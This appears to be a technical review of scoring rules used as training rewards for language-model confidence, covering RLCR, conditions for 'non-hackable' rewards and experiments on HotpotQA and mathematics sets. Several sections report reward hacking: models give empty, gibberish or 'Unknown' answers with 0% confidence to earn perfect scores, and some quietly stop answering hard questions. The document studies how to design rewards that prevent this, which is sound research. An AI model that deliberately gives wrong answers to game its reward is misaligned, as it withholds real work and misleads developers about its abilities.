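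In the earlier example with k = 1.5 and p = 0.7, falsely reporting 100% would lower the expected reward by 1.5 × 0.3² = 0.135 without the floor. The floor adds 0.15 to the expected reward for that report, so lying yields 0.015 more than honesty. The honest report never reaches the floor. Shen and colleagues support their claim that honesty is essentially optimal by calculating that the floor affects an honest seller less than three times in 100,000, but this calculation concerns η(v) and doesn't bound η(r).

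The simulated market is safer than the yes-or-no case for another reason. All simulated reports have length 1, so the noise spreads every report's score equally, and the true vector has the highest average. Applying the same floor to every score can't put another report ahead of it. But with a yes-or-no outcome, the gap between the scores for right and wrong answers widens as the stated confidence moves away from 50%, so the most extreme reports gain most from a floor.

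The simulation had 50 sellers and 500 buyers, and 40% of the sellers shifted their claimed style towards what buyers wanted. The error is the average distance between claimed and true style vectors.

| | Error in claimed style | Sellers who lose money |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported style, no verification | 0.424 | 0% |
| Verification, no score | 0.219 | 12.0% |
| Quadratic score, no floor | 0.015 | 32.3% |
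| Quadratic score with floor | 0.015 | 0% |

In Shen and colleagues' simulation, a formula reduces the sellers' exaggeration as λ rises. The sellers don't choose their reports by comparing payments, and δ doesn't appear in the formula, so the two errors had to be equal. The equal errors therefore don't support the paper's conclusion that the floor doesn't reduce truthfulness.

The loss figures are also hard to interpret. Prices in the simulation are 1.15 times cost, so a seller loses money only if the score falls below about −0.22, which is why losses disappear with δ = 0.20 and return with δ = 0.25. But for an honest seller, such a score is about four standard deviations below the average, which doesn't fit with nearly a third of sellers losing money when there is no floor. Shen and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures.

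The floor is also only one influence on a seller. Exaggeration can attract buyers, and Shen and colleagues show that honesty is best only if the profit from those extra sales is no larger than the loss in score. In a test with real models, buyers using the marketplace needed 8.5% fewer training steps (95% confidence interval 1.0% to 15.9%) than buyers who relied on self-reported style. The test had no version without the floor, so it can't show what the floor contributed.

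### Why bound the reward, and what it costs

Liu and Saona give economic reasons for keeping payments between 0 and 1. The lower limit means the forecaster never has to pay, and the upper limit caps what the buyer of the forecast pays in every case. A limit on only the average payment would still allow very large payments in unlikely cases.

The main reason to bound a reward in training is that one extreme score can obscure the differences between the others. Suppose a group contains three right answers labelled 90%, 67% and 50%, and a wrong one labelled 99.9%. Under the logarithmic rule, the wrong answer scores −6.9 and pulls the group's average down to −2.0. The 90% label is then 1.92 above the average and the 50% label 1.33 above it, so training reinforces both by similar amounts. Under the quadratic rule, they are 0.33 and 0.09 above the average. The 90% label therefore gets 3.6 times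 as much reinforcement as the 50% label, compared with 1.4 times under the logarithmic rule. This suggests that training will be steadier with a bounded reward, but it doesn't prove that an unbounded one fails.

Bounding the score limits how strongly the reward can punish dishonesty. Without bounds, a developer could multiply the score by 100 and make the penalty for every misreport 100 times as large. The limit follows from Schervish's theorem, which describes any proper rule as a set of weights on thresholds t. As the stated confidence goes from 0% to 100%, the score for a right answer rises by the weighted total of 1 − t over all thresholds, and the score for a wrong answer falls by the weighted total of t. Neither change can exceed 1, so the weights add up to at most 2.

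S uses the full 2 and spreads it evenly across thresholds, so any rule within the same limits that penalizes errors more around some thresholds must penalize them less around others. One of the bounded rules that Tan and colleagues construct has five times as much weight near 0% as near 100%, so it penalizes a slight overstatement less than an equally large understatement.

### Which bounded rules reward gathering information

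So far the model's belief p has been fixed. A forecaster can often improve a belief through laborious research, and a model might do so by reasoning longer to check its answer. This effort matters for the reward only if it is penalized, for example through a deduction for long replies. The benefit of the research is the rise in the expected honest score, G.

In an example from Liu and Saona, a forecaster starts at 50% and can pay for an assessment that moves the belief to 75% or 25% with equal probability. Under S, the assessment raises the honest score from 0.75 to 0.8125, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 0.0625. Under the zero-one rule, which gives 1 when the forecaster favours the outcome that occurs, the honest score rises from 0.5 to 0.75, so the forecaster would pay up to 0.25, four times as much.

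No rule with payments between 0 and 1 does better here. Liu and Saona credit *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, by Li, Hartline, Shan and Wu, with the general result for a forecaster who cares only about the average payment. The best rule has a V-shaped curve G with its kink at the belief held before the research, and puts all its weight on that threshold, where the research can change which side the forecaster favours. If the starting belief is 70%, one such rule pays 1 when the report is below 70% and the event does not occur, 3/7 when the report is 70% or more and the event occurs, and nothing otherwise.

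These rules are proper but not strictly proper, so they give the strongest incentive to learn but no incentive to report exactly what one has learned. Averaging S and the zero-one rule is a compromise that stays between 0 and 1. In the example, the assessment is worth 0.156 under this average, and the honest report is again the only best one, but the penalty from S for each error is halved.

### When attitude to risk matters

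All these results assume that only the average payment matters. Liu and Saona show that a person who dislikes risk may prefer a dishonest report. An analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success receives 100 times the quadratic score S. An honest report of 75% pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, which averages 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst prefers it.

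Liu and Saona represent caution by the utility −exp(−θz) for a payment z, where a larger θ means stronger aversion to risk. With S itself as the payment, setting the derivative of expected utility to zero gives the best report:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln[q/(1 − q)] + θ(2q − 1)

For a belief of 75%, the best report is about 68% at θ = 1 and 64% at θ = 2. If the designer knows θ, they can transform the payments to make the honest report best again. No fixed payments can do this for all degrees of caution and still elicit the exact probability. Liu and Saona prove that any fixed rule that makes honest reporting optimal for every degree of caution either ignores the report or depends only on which side of 50% it falls, apart from some freedom at 0% and 100%.

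The designer can avoid this problem with a lottery that awards a fixed prize with probability S, instead of paying S in money. Anyone who prefers a higher chance of the prize should then report honestly. Honesty gives the analyst an 81.25% chance of winning, compared with 75% for the safe report. The lottery works only because S lies between 0 and 1, so it can be used as a probability.

A model trained to maximize its average reward is risk-neutral (θ = 0), so it has no risk-related reason to misreport its confidence. The same distortions return if the reward is changed nonlinearly before the algorithm averages it. A cap acts like risk aversion because it removes part of the upside, while a floor acts like risk seeking because it removes part of the downside.

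Some training algorithms distort the reward by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation. In the earlier example of ten questions that a model can't tell apart, suppose it always gets seven right and always gets the other three wrong. Without the division, the seven weaker upward pushes balance the three stronger downward pushes at a stated confidence of 70%. The division makes all ten pushes equally strong at any stated confidence, so the seven outweigh the three and training moves the model towards 100%.

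Risk attitude could also matter when a prompt describes a scoring rule to a model not trained on it. Models can respond to such descriptions, as GPT-5-mini did when told how its answers would be scored. But the mathematics of the rule can't determine whether they maximize the average score or play safe, as people often do.

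## Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

So far the answer has been fixed and only the stated confidence could vary. In training, the model produces both, so it can get the full score of 1 under S by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as gibberish, and stating 0% confidence. If its best answer has a 70% chance of being right, giving that answer with 70% confidence scores only 0.79 on average.

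Models can quickly learn to earn a perfect quadratic score without answering correctly. Damani and colleagues took a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had already trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and continued training it with the quadratic score as the only reward. Accuracy fell from 63% to zero because the model wrote empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which gave it a perfect 0.00 on both Brier score and calibration error. When they applied the training only to the part of the reply that discusses and states the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62%. This preserves accuracy but doesn't train the model to improve its answers.

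### How large the correctness reward must be

Suppose a right answer earns an extra amount L, whatever the stated confidence. The reward is then La + S(q, a). For any given answer, the honest report is still best, and it earns

V(p) = Lp + 1 − p(1 − p) = 1 + (L − 1)p + p²

The slope of this payoff is L − 1 + 2p, which has its minimum, L − 1, at p = 0. If L is at least 1, a better answer always has a higher payoff. If L is below 1, the payoff falls as p rises from 0, so some worse answers have higher payoffs than better ones.

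| Success probability | L = 0 | L = 0.5 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

With L = 0.5, the payoff falls until p = 0.25 and returns to its starting value at p = 0.5. In general, it starts to rise at p = (1 − L)/2 and equals the payoff for a surely wrong answer at p = 1 − L. The model should try only if its best answer's chance of being right is above this second point. With L = 0.5 and a 40% chance of being right, trying earns 0.96 and gibberish earns 1, even though the payoff is already rising.

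Tan and colleagues point out that a model could also reach any success probability below its best one by writing gibberish only some of the time. But V is convex, so no probability in between gives a higher reward than the better of the two extremes. The model does best either to try fully or to give up completely.

### The RLCR reward

Damani and colleagues set L = 1 and subtract 1 from the total. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

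R = a − (q − a)²

A right answer given with confidence q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so the reward ranges from −1 to 1. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is 2pq − q², which equals p² when the model reports its confidence honestly (q = p).

The theorem has two parts. First, for any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. Second, among honestly labelled answers, the one most likely to be correct earns the highest average reward. The best reply is therefore the answer most likely to be correct, labelled with its true probability. Correcting the confidence of any other reply never lowers the average reward, and neither does then switching to the better answer, also labelled honestly.

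The first part holds for any proper rule, because the correctness reward doesn't depend on q. The proof of the second part uses the curve G, the honest expected score. Subtracting the two tangent formulas for a proper rule gives G′(p) = S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), so the honest payoff Lp + G(p) has slope

L + S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)

This is never negative if L is at least S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) at every p. That difference is how much higher the rule scores a wrong answer than a right one at the same stated confidence. For the quadratic rule it is 1 − 2p, which reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the difference cannot exceed 1, so L = 1 is enough for every such proper rule, including the spherical one.

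The theorem applies to whatever determines a, so if a learned grader's verdict replaces the real outcome, the reward favours the answer the grader is most likely to mark correct.

RLCR gives little incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the success probability from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the honest payoff by only 0.03, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by 0.17. A plain reward for correctness would add 0.10 in both cases. A developer can strengthen the incentive by increasing L. With L = 2, going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13, and the honest report is still best. The stated confidence then accounts for a smaller share of the differences in reward between replies.

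### Why the logarithmic rule fails

Under the logarithmic rule, the difference S(p, 0) − S(p, 1) is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0. No finite correctness reward can offset it for every p. With L = 1, the honest payoff is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The expected reward is zero at p = 0 and negative between p = 0 and about p = 0.65, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn more on average by writing gibberish with 0% confidence.

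Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with 0% confidence. After training on 10,000 examples with the logarithmic rule, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the quadratic rule, its accuracy reached 34.4%.

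The same failure did not appear on HotpotQA, where the model trained with the logarithmic rule got 59.5% right, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. The artificial task may have encouraged the failure because even good predictions there were usually well below the 65% mark and the invalid answer was described in the prompt. On HotpotQA, the model would have had to discover by itself that failing was beneficial.

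### The same reward from penalties for guessing

The RLCR reward can also be derived from the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. The test-taker should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive exactly when p is above t.

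Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first used this scheme directly. They drew a random t for each question, stated it in the prompt and rewarded the model accordingly. It didn't work well. The model's refusal rate hardly changed with t, and it refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

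They then had the model state a confidence q and applied the threshold afterwards. If q is at least t, the answer counts as given, and otherwise it counts as a refusal. The reward is the average over all thresholds between 0 and 1. To keep the penalty finite, multiply each payment by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t. Thresholds above q contribute nothing, because there the model refuses. Adding up the payments for thresholds from 0 to q gives

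right answer: q − q²/2

wrong answer: −q²/2

Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is the RLCR reward. Wu and colleagues scale the scores slightly differently and reach the same result. The reward thus measures how well one stated confidence serves a range of users, from those who accept any guess to those who want near-certainty.

Without the factor 1 − t, the reward for a right answer would be q, and the reward for a wrong one would be q + ln(1 − q), which has no lower limit. A wrong answer labelled 99% would then get −3.6 instead of −0.98. Wu and colleagues also tried giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, which produces a logarithmic reward. They kept it finite by clipping the confidence before scoring it.

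They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition-style problems.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29.1% | 0.599 | 0.715 |
| Correctness reward only | 36.1% | 0.518 | 0.786 |
| All thresholds weighted equally | 39.5% | 0.161 | 0.902 |
| More weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.179 | 0.854 |
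| GPT-5, prompted without this training | 68.0% | 0.208 | 0.706 |

The third model would have had a Brier score of 0.239 if it had always reported 39.5% confidence. Its actual score of 0.161 shows that its confidence helped distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 solved far more problems, but its confidence was worse at making this distinction.

The training helped less on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, where the same model got 5.8% right. Its Brier score improved from 0.762 to 0.341, and Wu and colleagues describe its calibration as on par with that of much larger models. But stating 5.8% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.055, so the model was still badly overconfident outside mathematics.

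They also tried a measure that requires no stated confidence. Their training algorithm uses a second network, the critic, to predict the reward. With a plain correctness reward, this prediction estimates the probability of success. It scored 0.141 on BeyondAIME, better than any of the stated confidence figures, but did poorly on SimpleQA, scoring 0.525.

### Conditions that rule out deliberate errors

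Tan and colleagues generalize the RLCR theorem to schemes where the correctness reward may itself depend on the stated confidence. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme "non-hackable" if it has three properties:

- f rises and g falls as the stated confidence increases.
- The honest report earns the highest average reward.
- The honest payoff increases with the success probability.

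In the weak version of the definition, ties are allowed. For smooth f and g, a scheme is weakly non-hackable exactly when

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q ≤ 0 for every q between 0 and 1

and f is at least as large as g as q approaches 0.

The equality comes from the average reward, pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q). If honesty is best, the slope of this average, pf′(q) + (1 − p)g′(q), must be zero at q = p, and rearranging gives the two equal fractions. Their sign makes the honest report a maximum rather than a minimum. If the fractions are strictly negative, every dishonest report gets a lower average reward.

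The last condition prevents deliberate errors. The slope of the honest payoff is f(p) − g(p). Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest near p = 0, so it only needs checking there. This means that when confidence is almost zero, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Under RLCR both earn 0, which just satisfies the condition. Under S alone, the right answer earns 0 and the wrong one earns 1, so the condition fails. The plain 1-or-0 reward satisfies only the weak version.

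Tan and colleagues also prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme is a weighted sum of the penalties for guessing, plus a fixed amount for right answers and an equal or smaller fixed amount for wrong ones. The two ways of arriving at RLCR therefore give the same family of rewards.

### Deliberate errors in training

Tan and colleagues tested whether models exploit flawed rewards in practice by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct with different rewards on four datasets. BigMath and DeepMath-103K contain mathematics problems. HotpotQA includes source passages with its questions, and HotpotQA-Modified omits two of these passages, which makes a question harder if they were relevant.

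Their reward Brier-k is a − k(q − a)². Brier-1 is the RLCR reward, and Brier-2 is equivalent to L = 0.5, so a model should give up below a 50% chance of success. Log-1 adds a correctness reward of 1 to the logarithmic rule. The table shows the percentage of right answers after training on some of the datasets:

| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified, easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
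| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 32.3 |
| Brier score only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log-1 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Brier-2 | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 31.9 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 31.2 |

On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell under Brier-2 much as the theory predicts. The model gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions than it did under the correctness reward, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. Late in training, models sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues warn that this selective failure can be hard to notice, because overall accuracy may still rise during training while the model stops answering the hard questions. Under Brier-1, accuracy stayed close to its level under the correctness reward.

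The theory is less successful at predicting when a model will exploit a flaw. On BigMath, Brier-2 did almost no damage, even though the model got only a third of the hard problems right. On DeepMath, accuracy collapsed at every level of difficulty, even on easy problems, more than half of which the model could solve. A model that recognized the problems it was likely to solve would have earned more by answering them. Training may have become stuck, because once every reply to a problem is a wrong answer with 0% confidence, all the replies earn the same reward and nothing pushes the model to try answering again. Tan and colleagues leave the conditions for such a collapse to future work.

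They also found a workable version of the logarithmic rule, which uses a correctness reward equivalent to L = 5.3 and allows no confidence below about 0.5%. Within the allowed range, better answers always receive a higher reward. Accuracy was 20.9% on the hard questions of HotpotQA-Modified and 53.3% on DeepMath's easy problems.

Satisfying the conditions doesn't guarantee good accuracy, however. The unbounded reward derived earlier, which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, so the model has no incentive to fail. It did well on most datasets, but the model trained with it got only 33.1% of DeepMath's easy problems right. One possible reason is that it penalizes confident errors severely. Another is that when the probability of success is low, its expected reward for honest confidence is only about half of RLCR's, so it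 rewards progress on hard problems even less.

### Rewards that favour over- or underconfidence

Training may stop before the model's reported confidence is fully honest, and the direction of the remaining error can then depend on which mistakes the scoring rule penalizes more. Tan and colleagues say that a rule has overconfidence bias if it always penalizes overstating the probability less than understating it by the same amount, and underconfidence bias if it always penalizes overstating more.

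They construct two families of rules, called Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k. The first puts more weight on low thresholds and the second on high ones, and a larger k makes the imbalance stronger. They order their rewards as in this table, from the overconfident end to the underconfident end. The costs are for a model with p = 0.7:

| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
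| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The correctness reward has no bias in either direction, but it belongs at the top because Overconfidence-k approaches it as k grows.

The trained models broadly followed this order. Tan and colleagues measured the gap between accuracy and average confidence for Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B. Models trained with the correctness reward were the most overconfident, those trained with Overconfidence-1000 were slightly less overconfident, and overconfidence tended to decrease further down the list. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5 was well calibrated after training with either Brier-1 or the hybrid. The exception was Qwen3 on DeepMath, where many replies had an invalid format.

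These results don't isolate the effect of the imbalance. Overconfidence-1000 penalizes a wrong answer given with 90% confidence only a tenth as much as Brier-1 does, so it does little to correct a model that starts out overconfident. The weak penalty alone could explain why the model stayed overconfident.

### Where to put the zero

Adding the same constant to the reward for every answer changes neither the best confidence nor the best answer. If an algorithm compares each reply's reward with its group's average, a constant added to every reward cancels out. But some replies, such as refusals or those from which a program can't extract a confidence, may receive a fixed reward outside the scoring rule. The constant then determines whether answering earns more than that fixed reward.

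Suppose these other replies earn 0:

| Reward for an answer | Honest payoff | When a refusal pays more |
|---|---|---|
| a + S | 1 + p² | never |
| RLCR | p² | never, with a tie at p = 0 |
| RLCR − 0.25 | p² − 0.25 | p below 0.5 |
| RLCR − 1 | p² − 1 | always, except for a tie at p = 1 |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make. If a developer writes the reward as a loss, with 0 as the best possible result, then refusing, which earns 0, is at least as good as any answer. Rescaling carries a similar risk. Converting RLCR to the range from 0 to 1 turns an honest payoff of p² into (1 + p²)/2, so the reward for refusing must rise from 0 to 0.5 to keep the same incentive.

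The table assumes honest confidence, which a model may not have at the start of training. Under RLCR the average reward is 2pq − q², which is negative whenever the stated confidence is more than twice the success probability. A model that is right 40% of the time but always says 90% earns an average of −0.09 per answer. If a reply with an invalid format earns 0, the model could increase its reward by breaking the format instead of lowering its confidence. Damani and colleagues give a separate reward for following the format. A bonus of 1 for every valid reply would remove this incentive, because even a wrong answer with 100% confidence would then earn 0.

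A developer may also want the model to refuse when its chance p of being right is below some threshold τ. Under RLCR, the developer can do this by rewarding a refusal with τ², because an honest answer earns more than τ² on average exactly when p is above τ. For a threshold of 50%, a refusal should earn 0.25. The scoring program must recognize refusals. A deliberately wrong answer still earns at most 0.

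Tan and colleagues propose instead subtracting f(τ) from the reward for right answers and g(τ) from the reward for wrong ones. Because these amounts differ, the method also lowers the correctness reward, by 2τ for RLCR. They prove that the honest payoff, now (p − τ)², starts to rise at τ. But a surely wrong answer with 0% confidence now earns τ², and an honest answer earns more only when p exceeds 2τ. With τ = 0.25, the model earns the most by giving up this way on every question where its chance is below 50%, just as under Brier-2. With τ above 0.5, it would earn the most by giving up even when it is certain of the answer.

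## What training on real outcomes has shown

The RLCR theorem identifies the reply with the highest average reward. It doesn't guarantee that training will find this reply, or that a model will stay calibrated on questions unlike those it trained on. Experiments on questions with known answers or observed results show how well training achieves both.

### RLCR on HotpotQA

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. For a third of the questions, these included both paragraphs needed for the answer, for a third they included one, and for a third they included neither, so the model often had to answer from memory or guess. The model wrote 32 replies to each question, each containing reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0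 and 1. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with only the 1-or-0 reward for correctness and asked for its confidence afterwards. They also trained separate predictors to judge whether that model's answers were right. One was a classifier built from a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, and another was a much smaller probe that took the first model's internal activations as input. The tests used 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each given with the two paragraphs needed to answer it, and six other question sets.

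| | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| The same, with probe | 63.0% | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

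The margin of error on each HotpotQA accuracy is about 3 points, so the difference between 62.1% and 63.0% is not evidence that the calibration term reduces accuracy. The calibration error of 0.03 is about as low as this test can measure, because a perfectly calibrated model that spread its confidence evenly over the ten bins would have an error of about 0.03 on 1,000 questions by chance.

The model trained only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence in almost every answer. Its calibration error of 0.37 is therefore its error rate, and its AUROC of 0.50 is chance level.

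RLCR improved the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly by making the model's overall level of confidence more suitable. Stating 62.1% confidence in every answer would have given a score of 0.235, and telling right answers from wrong ones accounted for the rest of the improvement. Telling them apart matters more when some of the needed paragraphs are missing, because the questions then differ more in difficulty. On such a test, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.247 for stating the same confidence every time.

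RLCR also made the model write an analysis of its own uncertainty, which could have improved calibration without any change in the reward. To check this, Damani and colleagues had the correctness-only model write the same kind of analysis, and its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Skipping the analysis also shortened the average reply from 249 tokens to 113, and a developer may accept less accurate confidence estimates in exchange for shorter replies.

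RLCR reduced calibration error more for OLMo-2-7B than for Qwen3-8B, although the reward and the questions were the same. With OLMo-2-7B, the error was 0.38 under the correctness reward and 0.09 under RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, it was 0.36 and 0.23.

### Calibration away from the training task

RLCR's average calibration error on the six other sets was 0.21, seven times its error on HotpotQA. The average hides large differences:

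| Test set | Subject | RLCR accuracy | RLCR ECE | Correctness-only ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| GPQA | expert-level science | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500 | harder mathematics | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | trivia | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

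RLCR did best on TriviaQA, where it was about as accurate as on HotpotQA. It was too cautious on CommonsenseQA. Only 8.7% of its answers there were wrong, so overconfidence can explain at most 0.087 of the calibration error, and the rest must be underconfidence. On SimpleQA it was too confident, since underconfidence can explain at most 0.121 of the 0.34 calibration error. The model seems to have lowered its confidence far too little on hard sets and raised it far too little on easy ones, as if part of its confidence had stayed at a level that suited the training questions.

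Damani and colleagues call the correctness-only model's good calibration on CommonsenseQA a coincidence. The model stated 85% to 100% confidence on every dataset, and about 90% of its answers on this one happened to be right. RLCR's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.73 compared with 0.50. But someone who took the stated percentages at face value would have been better off with the correctness-only model on these questions.

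### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

For mathematics, Damani and colleagues used 15,000 Big-Math problems. They kept only problems with numerical answers because the checking program makes more mistakes on other forms, which can make training unstable. On three mathematics tests, RLCR averaged 72.7% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and had a higher AUROC, 0.78 compared with 0.67. RLCR's advantage on these problems was that it needed no second model.

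The model's analyses of its mathematics were vague and rarely mentioned a particular step. To improve them, the researchers had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, critique the base model's solutions to 500 problems, then trained the model to imitate the results before starting RLCR. This supervised warm-up raised AUROC to 0.78 and lowered the calibration error to 0.08. But accuracy on other kinds of questions fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up and 47.8% for the untrained model.

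They first suspected that the warm-up had made the model forget some of its earlier abilities. When they read the replies, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number where the answer belonged. All the training problems had numerical answers, so nothing in training had discouraged this. They added an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers as the answer, and accuracy recovered to 49.8%.

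### Training only the confidence

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, while *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) separates them. Llama 3 8B first answered a TriviaQA question, then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward applied only to this number, so the model couldn't earn a better score by making deliberate errors.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues used the logarithmic score as the reward. They describe clipping the confidence at 0.1% and 99.9% before scoring it, which is a harmless form of clipping. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. On questions with several right answers, where the model stated a confidence for each answer, training reduced the calibration error from 0.53 to 0.08.

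Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, used the quadratic rule without reinforcement learning. When a model is about to write its confidence, the network computes a probability for every figure it could write. Let πᵢ be the probability of writing the figure i on a scale from 0 to N. ConfTuner minimizes

Σ πᵢ (a − i/N)²

which is the average Brier penalty over all the figures the model might write. For example, if the model would write 90% with probability 0.8 and 50% with probability 0.2, and the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.698. Reinforcement learning has to estimate this average by letting the model write figures and scoring them. ConfTuner calculates it exactly and adjusts the network to reduce it. Li and colleagues prove that this penalty has the same best report as the quadratic rule on any limited scale, the figure nearest to p.

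This makes training much cheaper. ConfTuner used 2,000 questions with one answer each and took 4 minutes on four graphics processors, whereas each Rewarding Doubt run took seven days on one processor of the same type. The table shows calibration error on each method's own training task:

| | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.277 | 0.026 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.362 | 0.130 |
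| | Gemma 2 9B | 0.321 | 0.092 |
| ConfTuner, HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 |
| | Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 |

Both methods nearly eliminated Llama's calibration error but left much of Qwen's. After ConfTuner training, Qwen got 28.6% of the questions right and had a calibration error of 0.421. Stating about 30% confidence every time would have removed almost all of that error. It would also have scored better under the loss function, but training stopped well short of it.

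As with RLCR, good calibration didn't always carry over to other tasks. The Llama 3 model that Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained on TriviaQA improved from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions. On CommonsenseQA its calibration error went from 0.282 to 0.293, although its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Li and colleagues tested the effect of the training task directly by training Llama once on HotpotQA and once on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K:

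| Training task | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.041 | 0.128 |
| GSM8K | 0.231 | 0.075 |

Each version was better calibrated on the task it was trained on. The version trained on mathematics had more than five times the error of the other version on HotpotQA.

### Probabilities of decisions

In work at Amazon, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues studied a different kind of confidence (*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*). Their models choose from a fixed list, such as "safe" and "unsafe" for a content filter, and the confidence is the probability the model assigns to the chosen option's token. The model doesn't have to state its confidence separately, which saves time in a system that makes many decisions.

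They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 500 examples per task. One method was ordinary supervised training on the right option. The other was reinforcement learning with a 1-or-0 reward, in which the model reasoned before deciding. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, on the tasks it trained on, were:

| | CommonsenseQA accuracy | ECE | Content moderation accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
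| Before training | 80.5% | 0.168 | 81.8% | 0.173 |
| Supervised training | 81.3% | 0.060 | 88.1% | 0.039 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 0.148 | 88.8% | 0.107 |

This fits the theory. The penalty in supervised training is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right option, which is a proper scoring rule applied to the same number that serves as the confidence. The 1-or-0 reward doesn't depend on that number. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of the small improvement under reinforcement learning to higher accuracy, because the model's confidence stayed close to 100% on most decisions.

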